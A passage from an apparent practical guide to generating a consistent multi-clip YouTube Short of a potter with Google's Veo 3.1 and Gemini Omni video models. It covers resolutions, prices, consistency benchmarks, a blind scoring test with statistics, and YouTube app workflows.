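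Other evidence favours upscaling. In summer 2026, Google's help page for Flow listed credit charges for "1080p upscaling" and "4K upscaling" for all models, separate from the charge for generating the clip. According to TrustList, a software directory that took its figures from Google's price page, Google also describes the larger sizes of Omni 1.2 as "with upsampling", which means the same thing. Omni is a different model, but this suggests that Google uses the same approach across its video tools.

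Veo's prices also suggest that it generates a small clip, then enlarges it with an upscaler that needs less compute than generating in 4K. If the patches stay the same size, a 4K frame has nine times as many as a 720p one. Attention compares patches in pairs, so full attention would take about 81 times as much work at 4K. Google charges only 50% more for 4K with the standard model, though companies don't have to price by cost.

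When Google added 1080p to the API in 2025, Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* said that Veo 3 was capable of 4K but that the API limited its resolution. Google may therefore have had a version that worked at higher resolutions, though Neowin gives no evidence for this.

The 4K clips almost certainly come from an upscaler, and the 1080p clips very probably do too, because Google announced both as upscaled. They likely start at 720p, but that is less certain. "Directly generate" probably means that a developer gets the larger video from a single request, without having to upscale it separately.

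### The settings in the Gemini API

Developers choose the size by setting the resolution to "720p", "1080p" or "4k". Each request returns one video at 24 frames per second.

| Setting | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length without reference images | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Length with reference images | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Can extend an existing clip | Yes | No | No |
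| Available in Veo 3.1 Lite | Yes | Yes | No |

The length limits affect only the potter's fourth clip, which starts from a frame instead of reference images. At 720p it could last four seconds, enough for a smile and a short line. At 1080p or 4K the maker has to pay for eight seconds and trim the extra.

Google warns that requests take longer at higher resolutions and at busy times. If each request took the six-minute maximum, 16 attempts made one after another would take 96 minutes.

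Google keeps clips for only two days, so one generated on Friday will be gone by Monday. It is safest to download every usable clip straight away.

### Prices per second

Google charges developers for each second of video they generate, including clips they throw away. The Veo prices below are from Google's price list as of August 2026, and the Omni prices are from TrustList's reporting after the November launch.

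| Model | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $0.08 | Not available |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 | $0.104 | $0.209 |

Google bills Omni in tokens, the units its language models use. One second of 720p video counts as 5,792 tokens and costs about seven cents, at $12 per million tokens of video. gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) gives the same price. The first Omni Flash cost about ten cents per second, which fits the 30% reduction that Nangia announced. Developers also pay a little for the prompt and the pictures they send.

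Omni 1.2 can also make 360p video for $0.023 per second. All four potter clips would cost 74 cents at that size. The potter's face would be about 100 pixels tall, too small to judge the likeness, but the maker could check the action, the camera and the timing.

These prices change quickly. In 2025, Google cut the price of Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 per second and Veo 3 Fast from $0.40 to $0.15, according to Neowin. Other companies that offer Veo set their own prices. In October 2026, fal, a service that runs other companies' models, still charged $0.15 per second for Veo 3.1 Fast, 50% more than Google's 720p price in August.

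Veo 3.1 may also no longer be available in the Gemini API. AKOOL, which sells AI video tools, wrote in October that Google had shut down the API's preview versions of Veo 3.1 on the 22nd. Google's August price list includes Veo 3.1 there only as a preview, so the shutdown would have removed it from the API completely. Google's December release notes don't list Veo 3.1 among the models it is retiring, but they wouldn't need to if it had already gone. Until Google's own pages settle this, developers should send one cheap test request before planning a budget. Google Cloud still offers Veo 3.1, though Google warns that prices there may differ.

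### What the potter's Short costs

Some clips will have the wrong face or a third hand, so the maker has to pay for more than 32 seconds. The average cost depends on the acceptance rate, the share of generated clips that are good enough to use:

cost = price per second × seconds ÷ acceptance rate

If 50% of attempts are usable, the four clips take eight attempts on average. With Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p, they cost $0.10 × 32 ÷ 0.5 = $6.40. The maker can estimate the percentage of usable attempts by judging a first batch of clips.

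| Model and resolution | 80% usable | 50% usable | 25% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, 720p draft | $16.00 | $25.60 | $51.20 |
| Veo 3.1, 4K final | $24.00 | $38.40 | $76.80 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 720p draft | $4.00 | $6.40 | $12.80 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 4K final | $12.00 | $19.20 | $38.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p draft | $2.00 | $3.20 | $6.40 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p draft | $2.80 | $4.48 | $8.96 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash, 4K final | $8.36 | $13.38 | $26.75 |

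The share of usable clips can affect the cost of a video more than resolution does. With standard Veo 3.1, a 4K video costs $24 if 80% of the clips are usable, while a 720p video costs more than twice as much if only 25% are. Lite is the cheapest Veo model, but it may not accept the potter's reference images, which would probably leave fewer usable clips. Google charges about seven cents for a standard Nano Banana 2 image, so three reference images add only about 20 cents.

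These figures are averages, so bad luck can raise the bill. At a 50% success rate, eight attempts produce at least four usable clips only 64% of the time, while 12 attempts do so 93% of the time. A careful maker would budget for 12 attempts, or $9.60 with Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but more attempts won't help if a flawed reference image spoils every clip.

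### When a cheap draft saves money

The Veo API can't turn a good 720p draft into 4K, as Google's table of settings has no option for upscaling an existing clip. A new request at 4K generates a different video, even with the same seed, and that video can also fail.

Drafting every clip first is poor value if the prompts already work. If half of the Veo 3.1 Fast drafts are usable, drafting until all four clips are usable and then generating them again in 4K costs $6.40 + $19.20 = $25.60, compared with $19.20 for going straight to 4K.

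Drafts save money when they reveal faults that the maker can fix. Drafting each clip once at 720p costs $3.20. If better prompts and reference images then raise the acceptance rate from 25% to 50%, the 4K bill falls from $38.40 to $19.20, and the maker saves $16 after paying for the drafts.

Generating everything at 720p and enlarging only the best four clips is usually cheaper. It also keeps the performances the maker has approved. Flow offered upscaling as a separate step in the summer, and video editors can use other upscaling software.

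### What a subscription covers

Flow users pay in credits. In January 2026, Google gave AI Pro subscribers 1,000 credits a month and Ultra subscribers 25,000. A Veo 3.1 Fast clip cost 20 credits and a Quality clip, which used the standard model, cost 100, so a Pro subscriber could make 50 Fast clips or 10 Quality clips a month. In May, Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, listed 200 credits for the cheaper Plus plan, 1,000 for Pro, and 10,000 or 25,000 for Ultra, depending on the version.

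The choice of models in Flow has since narrowed. Google's current help page lists 5 December 2026 as the retirement date for Veo 3.1 Fast, Veo 3.1 Quality and Omni 1.1. Users can move to Omni 1.2 or Veo 3.1 Lite. Lite makes 720p clips for ten credits each, or five for Ultra subscribers.

In the summer, an eight-second Omni clip cost 25 credits. If Omni 1.2 costs the same, eight attempts at the potter's clips would use 200 credits, which is a Plus subscriber's whole monthly allowance or a fifth of a Pro subscriber's. Subscribers could upscale to 1080p for free, but only Ultra subscribers could upscale to 4K. That cost 50 credits per clip, which would bring the potter's total to 400.

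People without a subscription got 50 credits a day in August, according to Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models. That would be enough for two Omni clips a day, so the eight attempts would take four days.

Editing a clip with Omni cost 40 credits in the summer, more than generating a new one. At a 50% acceptance rate, a new usable clip costs 50 credits on average, so an edit is cheaper only if it works more than 80% of the time. At a 25% rate, the average rises to 100 credits, and an edit is cheaper if it works more than 40% of the time. Changing the colour of an apron in an otherwise good clip will probably work often enough to be worth trying, but replacing the potter's face is less likely to.

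### What a phone screen can show

A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, which is roughly 0.09 millimetres at a distance of 30 centimetres. On a phone screen 70 millimetres wide, each pixel of a 480p vertical video covers 0.15 millimetres, so the video may look soft. A 720p pixel covers 0.10 millimetres, just above the limit, and a 1080p pixel covers 0.06, which is below it. A 4K pixel would cover 0.03 millimetres, far too small to see. Many phones shrink 4K video before showing it because their screens are only about 1080 pixels wide.

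For a Short that people will watch on phones, 1080p is therefore the highest resolution normally worth paying for. With standard Veo 3.1 it costs the same as 720p, and with Fast it adds only 64 cents to 32 seconds of video, before any retries. The maker should still compare the potter's face in a 720p clip and a 1080p one, and choose 720p if the face looks natural there but waxy at 1080p.

Paying for 4K makes more sense if the video will also play on a television or a shop display, or if a client requires it. It is less useful for cropping. An editor can cut a 1080 by 1920 close-up of the potter's hands out of a 4K frame, but if Veo started at 720p, that area originally had only 360 by 640 pixels. Generating the close-up as a separate clip gives the hands four times as many original pixels.

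## Judging whether the clip is good enough

To decide which clips to keep, the maker has to check whether the character looks the same in each clip as in the reference images and the other clips. The potter's nose might be slightly too long in clip 1 and slightly too short in clip 3. Both faces would be close to her portrait, but they could differ enough from each other to look like sisters rather than the same woman.

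Researchers have turned these comparisons into scores that help rank models over hundreds of clips, but each score misses faults that a viewer would notice straight away.

### Measuring a face

A face-recognition network converts a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network to give similar lists to photographs of the same person and different lists to photographs of different people. Software then compares a video frame (a) with the portrait (b) by calculating the cosine of the angle between their lists:

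likeness = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the faces have nothing in common. Researchers usually average it over many frames.

A face can change late in a clip without lowering its average score much. If the potter scores 0.7 for six seconds and 0.3 for the last two, her average is still 0.6. In *OpenS2V-Nexus*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models that make videos from reference images. They found that likeness commonly declined as clips went on, and that it also declined as the number of reference images rose. The last second of a clip is therefore the best place to start checking.

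*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight models, reports that automatic tools also have trouble with cartoon characters and with large changes of pose or expression. A face score also doesn't measure the potter's hands or clothes.

Comparing every clip only with the portrait doesn't show how well the clips match each other. Suppose clips 1 and 3 both score 0.7 against the portrait. If their errors are unrelated, they score only about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 against each other, and in the worst case about zero. Measuring consistency across a whole video therefore also requires comparing the clips in pairs.

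### Measuring clothes, objects and the prompt

To measure how closely an apron or a vase matches its reference image, researchers use general-purpose image networks such as CLIP. Older benchmarks compare the whole frame with the reference image, so shelves and walls in the background affect the apron's score.

Yuan and colleagues find the object in each frame and crop around it. They check that the crop matches the object's name, then compare the crop with the reference image. But they average the scores only over frames in which the software finds the object, so a clip may lose no points if an apron disappears halfway through.

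General image features can also miss small details. In MultiRef-Compass, Gemini Omni and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.1 had almost the same automatic likeness score, 0.597 and 0.595, but an AI judge looking specifically at fine details gave HappyHorse 4.85 out of 5 and Omni 4.44. Only the second measure is likely to detect a fault like a missing apron pocket.

A single picture doesn't show what the back of an object should look like. *MV-S2V* (2026) describes a test that uses four views of each of 35 objects. The test software estimates the object's three-dimensional shape from the video and checks whether it matches the shape in the pictures.

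Measures of how well a clip matches its prompt compare the text with the frames in a similar way. CLIP can take only 77 tokens of text, so the end of the potter's 130-word first prompt wouldn't affect the score. A single score also doesn't show which instruction the model missed.

Newer benchmarks use checklists instead. *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) has 12,172 checklist items for 813 test cases, about 15 per case, which Gemini 3.1 Pro uses to judge the videos. Checklist scores for likeness to the references had a rank correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 when the judge gave one overall mark.

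An AI judge can still misinterpret a question. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the question was whether someone adjusted the position of a plant. The judge marked down videos in which the person picked up the plant and put it somewhere else, because it interpreted "adjust" as a small correction. The researchers added a second round, in which the judge compares its marks for all the models and corrects such inconsistencies.

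### Why a stiff copy scores well

A likeness score is highest when the frame looks exactly like the reference image. If a model pastes the potter's portrait into the workshop and leaves her face still for eight seconds, every frame scores close to 1. Bending over the wheel, frowning and turning to the window each lower the score, even though anyone would still recognise her.

Yuan and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to rank models by face similarity alone. VideoMaker had the highest face similarity of the models they tested on people, at 76%, but the lowest scores for naturalness (47%) and agreement with the prompt (45%). Kling 1.6 scored only 41% for face similarity but had the highest naturalness, at 78%.

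To measure naturalness, they asked GPT-4o to rate sampled frames on a five-point scale based on common sense and physical laws. Individual frames don't show jerky movement, so the ratings don't account for it.

Zhang and colleagues correct the likeness score directly:

corrected likeness = likeness × naturalness

Naturalness runs from 0 to 1, and an AI judge lowers it when a subject looks pasted in. Likeness is then multiplied by naturalness, so a stiff copy with a likeness of 0.8 and a naturalness of 0.5 scores 0.4, while a livelier clip with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.54. The researchers give the example of SkyReels-V3, which copied a reference image straight into the video and dropped from fifth place to eighth after this correction.

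Someone testing by eye can avoid the same trap with prompts that make the potter change her pose and expression. If she only has to sit and face the camera, the tester can't tell a good likeness from a copied portrait.

### What preference votes measure

Several websites show visitors two videos that different models made from the same input, hide the models' names and ask which video is better. The sites convert the votes into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win against that model is

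share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means about 64% of the votes.

Votes reflect a clip's overall appeal, including movement and sound, which likeness scores don't measure. But a voter may prefer a lively clip in which the face is slightly wrong. A voter who sees only one clip from each model also can't tell whether the potter would look the same in the next one. In the image-to-video rankings, each model animates a single picture. This is closer to the potter's clip 4, which starts from a frame, than to the three clips made from reference images.

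### Where Veo 3.1 ranks

Artificial Analysis includes Veo 3.1 in its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Arena (2026), a public voting site, runs similar rankings and published an earlier one as LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2025). OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* and Agentpedia (2026) reproduce Arena's text-to-video results.

| Date | Source | Task | Version of Veo 3.1 | Best Veo 3.1 result | Leader |
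|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | LMArena | Image to video | Before the update | First, 1402 ± 16 | Google, probably Veo 3.1 |
| February 2026 | OpenEnvision Lab | Text to video | Not clear | First, 1392 ± 15 | Veo 3.1 |
| March 2026 | Arena | Image to video | Not clear | Second, 1402 ± 12 | xAI, 1404 ± 6 |
| June 2026 | Agentpedia | Text to video | Not clear | 1369 ± 11 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1527 ± 14 |
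| Mid-2026 | Artificial Analysis | Text to video with sound | January release | Fourth, 1094 ± 9 | Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0, 1211 |
| August 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Image to video with sound | January release | Tenth of 31, 1084 ± 7 | Seedance 2.0, 1191 ± 7 |

The two companies use different scales, so 1402 on one site isn't better than 1084 on the other.

Veo 3.1 was at or near the top last winter and has since fallen behind. All nine models ranked above it in August came out after January 2026. Gemini Omni Flash was third with 1182 points, which means voters should prefer it to Veo 3.1 about 64% of the time. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was only nine points ahead of Omni.

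The standard model costs much more than Veo 3.1 Fast but scored only 11 points higher, which corresponds to about 52% of the votes between them.

Without sound, Omni Flash ranked first in August, 28 points ahead of Seedance 2.0. With sound, it ranked third, which suggests that voters liked its soundtracks less than its pictures. That matters for a video in which the potter speaks.

Google's best Arena rating for image-to-video was 1402 in both December and March. Aigazine identifies the March entry as Veo 3.1 with sound at 1080p. The unchanged rating is weak evidence that voters saw no improvement from the January update, because each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points, the competing models had changed, and the January claims were about reference images.

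Artificial Analysis later changed who votes. In its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the ratings for video with sound come only from private evaluators it has vetted. Omni 1.1 Flash is fourth there with 1132 points, but that score isn't comparable with Omni Flash's 1182 because the voters changed.

### Google's own comparisons

Google ran its own test with reference images before the January update. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports a later test of Lite against Veo 3.1 Fast. Lite won 54.6% of comparisons on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts with an image.

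If each prompt counts as one vote, the 95% interval for the second result is about 43% to 51%. That includes 50%, so even 646 comparisons don't show which model is better at animating an image. Neither part of the test used reference images.

In its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind promised results on reference images once the model reached developers. The card also lists complete consistency through a series of edits as a remaining challenge. On its Omni product page, Google now claims "exceptional results" for video from references.

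### Benchmarks that use reference images

OpenS2V-Nexus, MultiRef-Compass and OmniVBench come closest to the potter's task, but none includes a score for Veo 3.1. The OpenS2V-Nexus tests were done before Google released Veo 3.1, and the two newer benchmarks test Google's Gemini Omni instead.

Zhang and colleagues mention Veo once, without giving figures or naming the version. They noticed that it kept the likeness of several Asian faces less well, and that Omni did better with them. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar weakness in models trained only on Western faces. Average scores can hide this weakness, so anyone making a video should test with pictures of the person who will appear in it.

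The Omni results are more detailed. Zhang and colleagues gave each model three reference images per case, the same number as the potter video uses. Omni came second overall, behind Seedance 2.0. It scored 4.63 out of 5 for matching each picture to the right role, just below Seedance's 4.64, but came only fifth of eight at preserving details. It had the best lip synchronisation, though the researchers warn that their measure gives higher scores to steady faces that look straight at the camera. Some of the researchers work on Kling, one of the rival models.

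In OmniVBench, from September 2026, Omni came fifth of 11 models with 70.8 points out of 100. Seedance 2.5 led with 72.7, and MiniMax H3, which anyone can download, had 72.4. Omni came sixth at combining several people, objects and settings, with 73.4 points against Seedance 2.5's 77.8. Its marks for following instructions on that task were among the highest, so it must have lost points on likeness or picture quality. Omni came first in narrative tasks, which include continuing a story from an earlier shot.

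Both tests suggest that Omni puts the right things in the right places but can lose some of their detail. The potter would probably wear her apron, but its pocket might be wrong. Both teams used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge, which could favor a Google model, although Omni won neither test. Both teams finished testing before Omni 1.2 came out.

In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance reports that its model beat Kling 3 Omni, Kling O1 and Vidu Q2 Pro in its own tests on every measure for video from references. Independent tests also rate Seedance highly, but results deserve some caution when a developer chooses the tasks and rivals.

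Public voters therefore preferred Omni to Veo 3.1, but on a different task. Anyone who wants to know which model works better with a particular set of reference images has to test both.

### Running a 20-clip test

Only people who kept clips from 2025 can still directly test Google's claim of better consistency. Others can use the same method to compare Veo 3.1 with Omni 1.2.

1. Choose the three reference images and the prompts for clips 1 and 3, which both show the potter's face. Use 9:16, 720p and eight seconds for both models.
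2. Generate ten clips from each prompt with each model, which gives 20 clips per model. Don't improve the prompts along the way or delete bad results.
3. Ask someone else to give the files random names and mix them together.
4. Have two people score every clip separately, with the reference images in front of them.
5. Reveal the models only after both people have finished.

At the August price, 20 clips cost $16 with Veo 3.1 Fast. With Omni 1.2 they cost about $11.

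The scorers give each clip 0, 1 or 2 points in five categories.

| Category | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | A different woman | Similar, but the nose, jaw or hairline changes | Clearly the same woman throughout |
| Clothes | Wrong colour or a missing garment | A small detail differs | Apron and T-shirt match |
| Setting | A different room | Some shelves or the window have moved | The workshop matches |
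| Motion | She barely moves, or a movement is impossible | Slightly stiff or jerky | Natural, and follows the prompt |
| Sound | Wrong words or unwanted speech | A small unwanted noise | Everything matches the prompt |

A sensible rule is to accept a clip if it scores 2 points for the face and has no zeros. The maker should set the rule before anyone watches the clips, because relaxing it for a favourite is tempting.

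Blocked requests also need counting, because a model can look reliable in a ranking even if its safety filters block the maker's pictures. Zhang and colleagues got Omni videos for only 245 of 300 cases because filters blocked the rest.

The two scorers will disagree about some clips. Suppose both accept 14 of the 20 and both reject three, while the first person accepts two that the second rejects and the second accepts one that the first rejects. They agree on 85% of the clips. But the first person accepts 80% and the second 75%, so they would agree on 65% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

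kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.57 is moderate. A much lower figure would suggest that the scoring rules are unclear. The scorers can watch the three disputed clips again, still without knowing which model made them, and decide together. If they accept one, the total is 15.

### What the result can prove

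Fifteen acceptable clips out of 20 is 75%, but another 20 clips would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true acceptance rates that fit the result. With p = 0.75, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.71 ± 0.18

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The range widens for the chance that four clips in a row all succeed at the first attempt. That chance is 32% (0.75⁴) if the true rate is 75%, but only 8% if it is 53% and about 62% if it is 89%.

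The test is too small to detect a modest improvement. If an older version produced 12 acceptable clips and the newer one 15, the observed rate is 15 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 40. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the older version had produced seven acceptable clips or fewer.

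The maker would need about 152 clips from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 75%. At eight seconds each, the clips would run for more than 40 minutes in total. This might be worthwhile for a company that makes hundreds of videos, but not for someone making one Short.

Twenty clips are still enough to reveal a common fault, such as an apron that loses its pocket in nine of them. The scores for each category are often more useful than the total for finding such faults.

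### Checking the potter's clips

The maker can judge the final four clips more simply by pausing each one near the end, comparing the still with the reference images, and looking for faults that would spoil the story.

| Clip | Reject it if | A small difference is fine in |
|---|---|---|
| 1: She starts work | Her face doesn't match the portrait when she looks up, or she says the wrong words | The pots on the shelves |
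| 2: Her hands shape the vase | She has an extra finger, the clay passes through her hand, or the vase has no flared rim | The blurred background |
| 3: She takes the vase from the shelf | Her face changes as she turns, or the vase is a different shape from the one in clip 2 | The light, since days have passed |
| 4: She shows it to the camera | The vase changes, her lips don't match the words, or she sounds unlike the woman in clip 1 | The speed of the camera movement |

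The maker should then watch all four clips in order on a phone, with the sound on. A clip that passes on its own may still look wrong next to the others, for example if the apron is a darker blue after the cut.

By this stage the maker has seen the portrait dozens of times and may notice differences that no viewer would, or miss one that has become familiar. A friend who hasn't seen any of the pictures can watch the video once and describe what happened. If the friend mentions two women, the maker should replace the clip where the second one seemed to appear.

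## Making the clip inside YouTube

The maker can also generate the potter clips in the apps used to publish them. Since January 2026, Ingredients to Video has been available in the main YouTube app, which includes the Shorts camera, and in YouTube Create, a separate editing app. Both apps are free, but they have fewer settings than Flow and probably produce less detailed video.

### Using the Shorts camera

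YouTube announced the feature on its community forum, and PPC Land reported how to open it. YouTube's *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features* doesn't cover Ingredients to Video, so steps 4 to 6 below follow its instructions for animating a photo, which are probably much the same.

1. Open the YouTube app and tap Create, the plus sign.
2. Tap "Create video" in the media gallery, or tap the icon in the top right corner and choose "Create video" there.
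3. Add up to three pictures, describe the scene and generate the clip.
4. Watch the preview, choose how much of the clip to use and tap Done.
5. Add any other clips or edits, then tap Next.
6. Enter the description and privacy setting, then tap Upload Short.

Setting the first test to private lets the maker watch it in the Shorts player before anyone else sees it.

YouTube requires the device language to be English. In May 2026, it listed 75 countries and territories where creators could use its AI tools for Shorts. The list included the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Japan, but no member of the European Union.

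### Using YouTube Create

YouTube Create suits the potter video better because it has a timeline for arranging the four clips. YouTube gives these steps for generating one:

1. Tap "Generate video" on the editor's toolbar or the banner on the home page.
2. Describe the video in the text box.
3. Tap Add and choose up to three reference images from the phone's gallery.
4. Tap Generate.
5. Tap "Use Video" to put the clip on the timeline.

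The creator repeats this for each clip, then arranges them in order and exports the video. The app can upload it to YouTube or save it to the phone.

In January, Ingredients to Video worked only in the Android version of YouTube Create, although the app had reached iPhones the month before, as Business Standard reported. YouTube hoped to bring the feature to iPhones within months. By May, YouTube's instructions listed it as available on "mobile devices" and didn't mention Android, so iPhone users probably have it too.

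| | Shorts camera | YouTube Create |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Clip length | Very probably 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Language | YouTube set to English | Very probably English prompts only |
| Countries, May 2026 | 75 for Shorts AI tools in general | Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, United States |
| Cost | Free | Free |

A creator in Yorkshire should therefore find the feature in the Shorts camera but not in YouTube Create, while one in France will probably find it in neither.

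### Whether the 900-character limit applies

YouTube Create has another Veo tool that starts from text alone, and YouTube states a 900-character prompt limit only for that tool. The tool makes four still images from the prompt, and the user picks one to turn into an eight-second video. The user can also choose from 11 visual styles and several kinds of light, including the soft morning light in the potter's prompts. But the tool doesn't take reference images, so it would probably show a different potter in each clip.

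YouTube's instructions for Ingredients to Video don't give a character limit. Users open both tools with the same "Generate video" button, so the two may share a text box and its limit. The potter video isn't affected, because its longest prompt has about 690 characters. Keeping longer prompts under 900 characters is the safe choice.

### Whether the clips are limited to 480p

In September 2025, YouTube added a version of Veo 3 Fast customised for Shorts. It makes 480p clips with little delay. YouTube doesn't explain the customisation, but the low resolution must save a lot of computing, which makes it cheaper to offer the tool free to millions of people.

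Ingredients to Video arrived with a newer model, Veo 3.1, so the 480p limit may not apply to it. YouTube linked the older model only to "certain" AI tools. Wong's announcement rules out 1080p and 4K upscaling in YouTube's apps, so clips made there are probably 480p or 720p.

The evidence leans towards 480p. PPC Land reported that Ingredients to Video makes "standard-definition" clips in both apps, a term that normally covers 480p but not 720p. The article gave no source for this and wrongly dated Veo 2's arrival on YouTube to July 2025. Better evidence is that in May 2026, four months after the update, YouTube was still directing Shorts users who wanted "higher resolutions like 720p" to other Google products such as Flow. It would have had less reason to do so if its new tool already made 720p video. But the advice appears in a passage about Veo 3 Fast that YouTube may not have updated.

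The resolution of an exported file doesn't show whether YouTube generated the clip at 480p, because YouTube Create exports video at 720p or 1080p, according to PPC Land, and enlarges smaller clips to fit. A better test is to make the potter's first clip in YouTube and again in Flow at 720p, then compare the weave of the apron and the lines around her eyes on the same phone. The two clips will differ in other ways, but if several YouTube clips consistently lacked fine detail, that would suggest they were generated at 480p.

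### What else YouTube's version gives up

Creators can change only the images and the prompt. YouTube's instructions include no option to set a seed, add a negative prompt, choose the last frame or extend a clip. Clips are vertical by default, so creators don't have to remember to select 9:16.

The missing controls matter most for the potter's fourth clip, which should start from the last frame of the third so that she holds the same vase. Shorts has a photo-to-video tool that animates a single picture, and users can write their own prompt. The maker could save a sharp still from the end of the third clip and animate that. The tool isn't available in the United Kingdom and may run on an older model than Ingredients to Video.

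A second option is to make clip 4 with Ingredients to Video and change the pictures. The maker can upload a portrait of the potter in her apron, a picture of the workshop and a still of the white vase. The vase should look similar, but the potter's position will change at the cut, so the clip should use a different camera angle.

PPC Land noted that YouTube's announcement didn't mention sound in Ingredients to Video. YouTube's version very probably has it, since Veo 3.1 generates sound elsewhere and so does the older Veo 3 Fast tool in Shorts. The maker should still use a test clip to check that the potter speaks before relying on her two lines.

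YouTube may also block the portrait. It designs its AI tools to help creators avoid photorealistic images of identifiable people, because such images could be misused for deepfakes. But its January announcement invited creators to upload photos of themselves, and YouTube doesn't explain how its filters distinguish those photos from the images it wants creators to avoid. If the potter is a real person, it's worth testing her portrait before preparing the other pictures.

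### From backgrounds to whole clips

YouTube's AI video tools began with backgrounds. In 2023, the company presented Dream Screen as an experiment that let a small group of creators appear in front of AI-generated still images. The next year, Dream Screen could also make moving backgrounds from a text prompt, according to Online Tech Tips' *YouTube Shorts’ Dream Screen Will Help Creators Generate AI Video Backgrounds* (2024).

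YouTube added Veo 2 to Dream Screen in February 2025. PetaPixel's *YouTube Rolls Out AI-Generated Green Screens for Shorts* (2025) describes how creators could use it to make backgrounds, or standalone clips to add to any Short. With standalone clips, a creator could make a Short without filming anything. To make a background, the creator typed a prompt, chose a still image and turned it into video.

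In July 2025, YouTube's *Unlock next level Shorts with new creation tools* announced photo to video, which let creators supply their own still image and also ran on Veo 2. The clips are six seconds long, according to PPC Land. The same announcement introduced the AI playground, a part of the app that collects YouTube's AI tools.

Veo 3 Fast added sound in September 2025. YouTube's *Unpacking the magic of our new creative tools* (2025) announced it first for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. YouTube's *Creator updates* records that three months later the company added "Make me move", which animates a photo of the user with a preset movement such as a karate routine. More than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025, according to YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026).

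Photo to video accepted only one picture. From January 2026, creators could use Ingredients to Video to combine several in the same clip, such as pictures of a potter, an apron and a workshop.

### Reimagine, avatars and Omni

YouTube's next tools let people change existing Shorts or put themselves into generated ones. PPC Land (2026) reports that YouTube tested Reimagine with a small group in February 2026. Reap, a company that sells video tools, says Reimagine launched in March and turns one frame of a Short into a new eight-second clip.

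In April, YouTube introduced avatars, which are digital copies of users that can appear in generated videos. The user records their face and voice once, then describes a scene for the avatar. 9to5Google reported that each clip lasts up to eight seconds and that users can make several in a row. YouTube built avatars on its Ingredients to Video features, but the recording also captures the user's voice, which pictures can't supply.

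If the potter is a real person making the video for her own channel, an avatar could keep her voice from changing between clips 1 and 4. YouTube requires her to be at least 18 and to own the channel, and only she can use the avatar. She has to record herself in a quiet room, without a hat or sunglasses, and with no other faces in the background. In YouTube Create, she can then select the avatar as a reference below the prompt. YouTube doesn't explain whether she can add pictures of the apron and the workshop to the same request, so she would need to test this first. The launch left out Europe, according to The Keyword.

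Gemini Omni followed on 19 May. YouTube made it free in YouTube Create and in Remix, the Shorts tool for building on an existing video (YouTube, 2026). *YouTube overhaul broadens search with ‘Ask YouTube’* (9to5Google, 2026) describes Omni's main use as changing other creators' Shorts.

With Omni, a user can remix up to ten seconds of an eligible Short by writing a prompt, choosing a suggestion or uploading up to three photos. Omni also makes new sound to suit the prompt and the original scene. At launch, this worked only in English and wasn't available in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Remix needs an existing Short, so a user can't start the potter video with it. YouTube Create can generate clips without one, but YouTube didn't say in its launch post whether Omni took over Ingredients to Video there.

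### What users find in December 2026

The menus may have changed since May, when YouTube's instructions matched the steps above. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported on 5 October that Omni was still in both apps and that YouTube was adding conversational editing. YouTube also promised in May to bring Omni to the AI playground "soon", but Stout doesn't say whether it did.

Conversational editing lets users type instructions instead of working on a timeline. *YouTube previews AI-powered Conversational Editing* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the tool assembled several clips from a phone's camera roll. Users could then ask for changes to the music, the lettering or the opening. Stout reports that it can also trim pauses and reorder clips, so the maker might ask it to shorten the silence before the potter speaks. Neither account shows it recoloring her apron, which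 is a task for Omni. Stout had no evidence of how well the tool worked, and some users may not have it yet because YouTube was releasing it gradually.

It is unclear which model now runs when someone taps "Create video" or "Generate video" and adds reference images. Google has moved the Gemini app and Flow to Omni, so YouTube may have switched too. If YouTube allows more than three reference images or clips longer than eight seconds, that would strongly suggest it uses Omni. Eight-second clips wouldn't prove that Veo 3.1 is still in use, because Omni can make them too.

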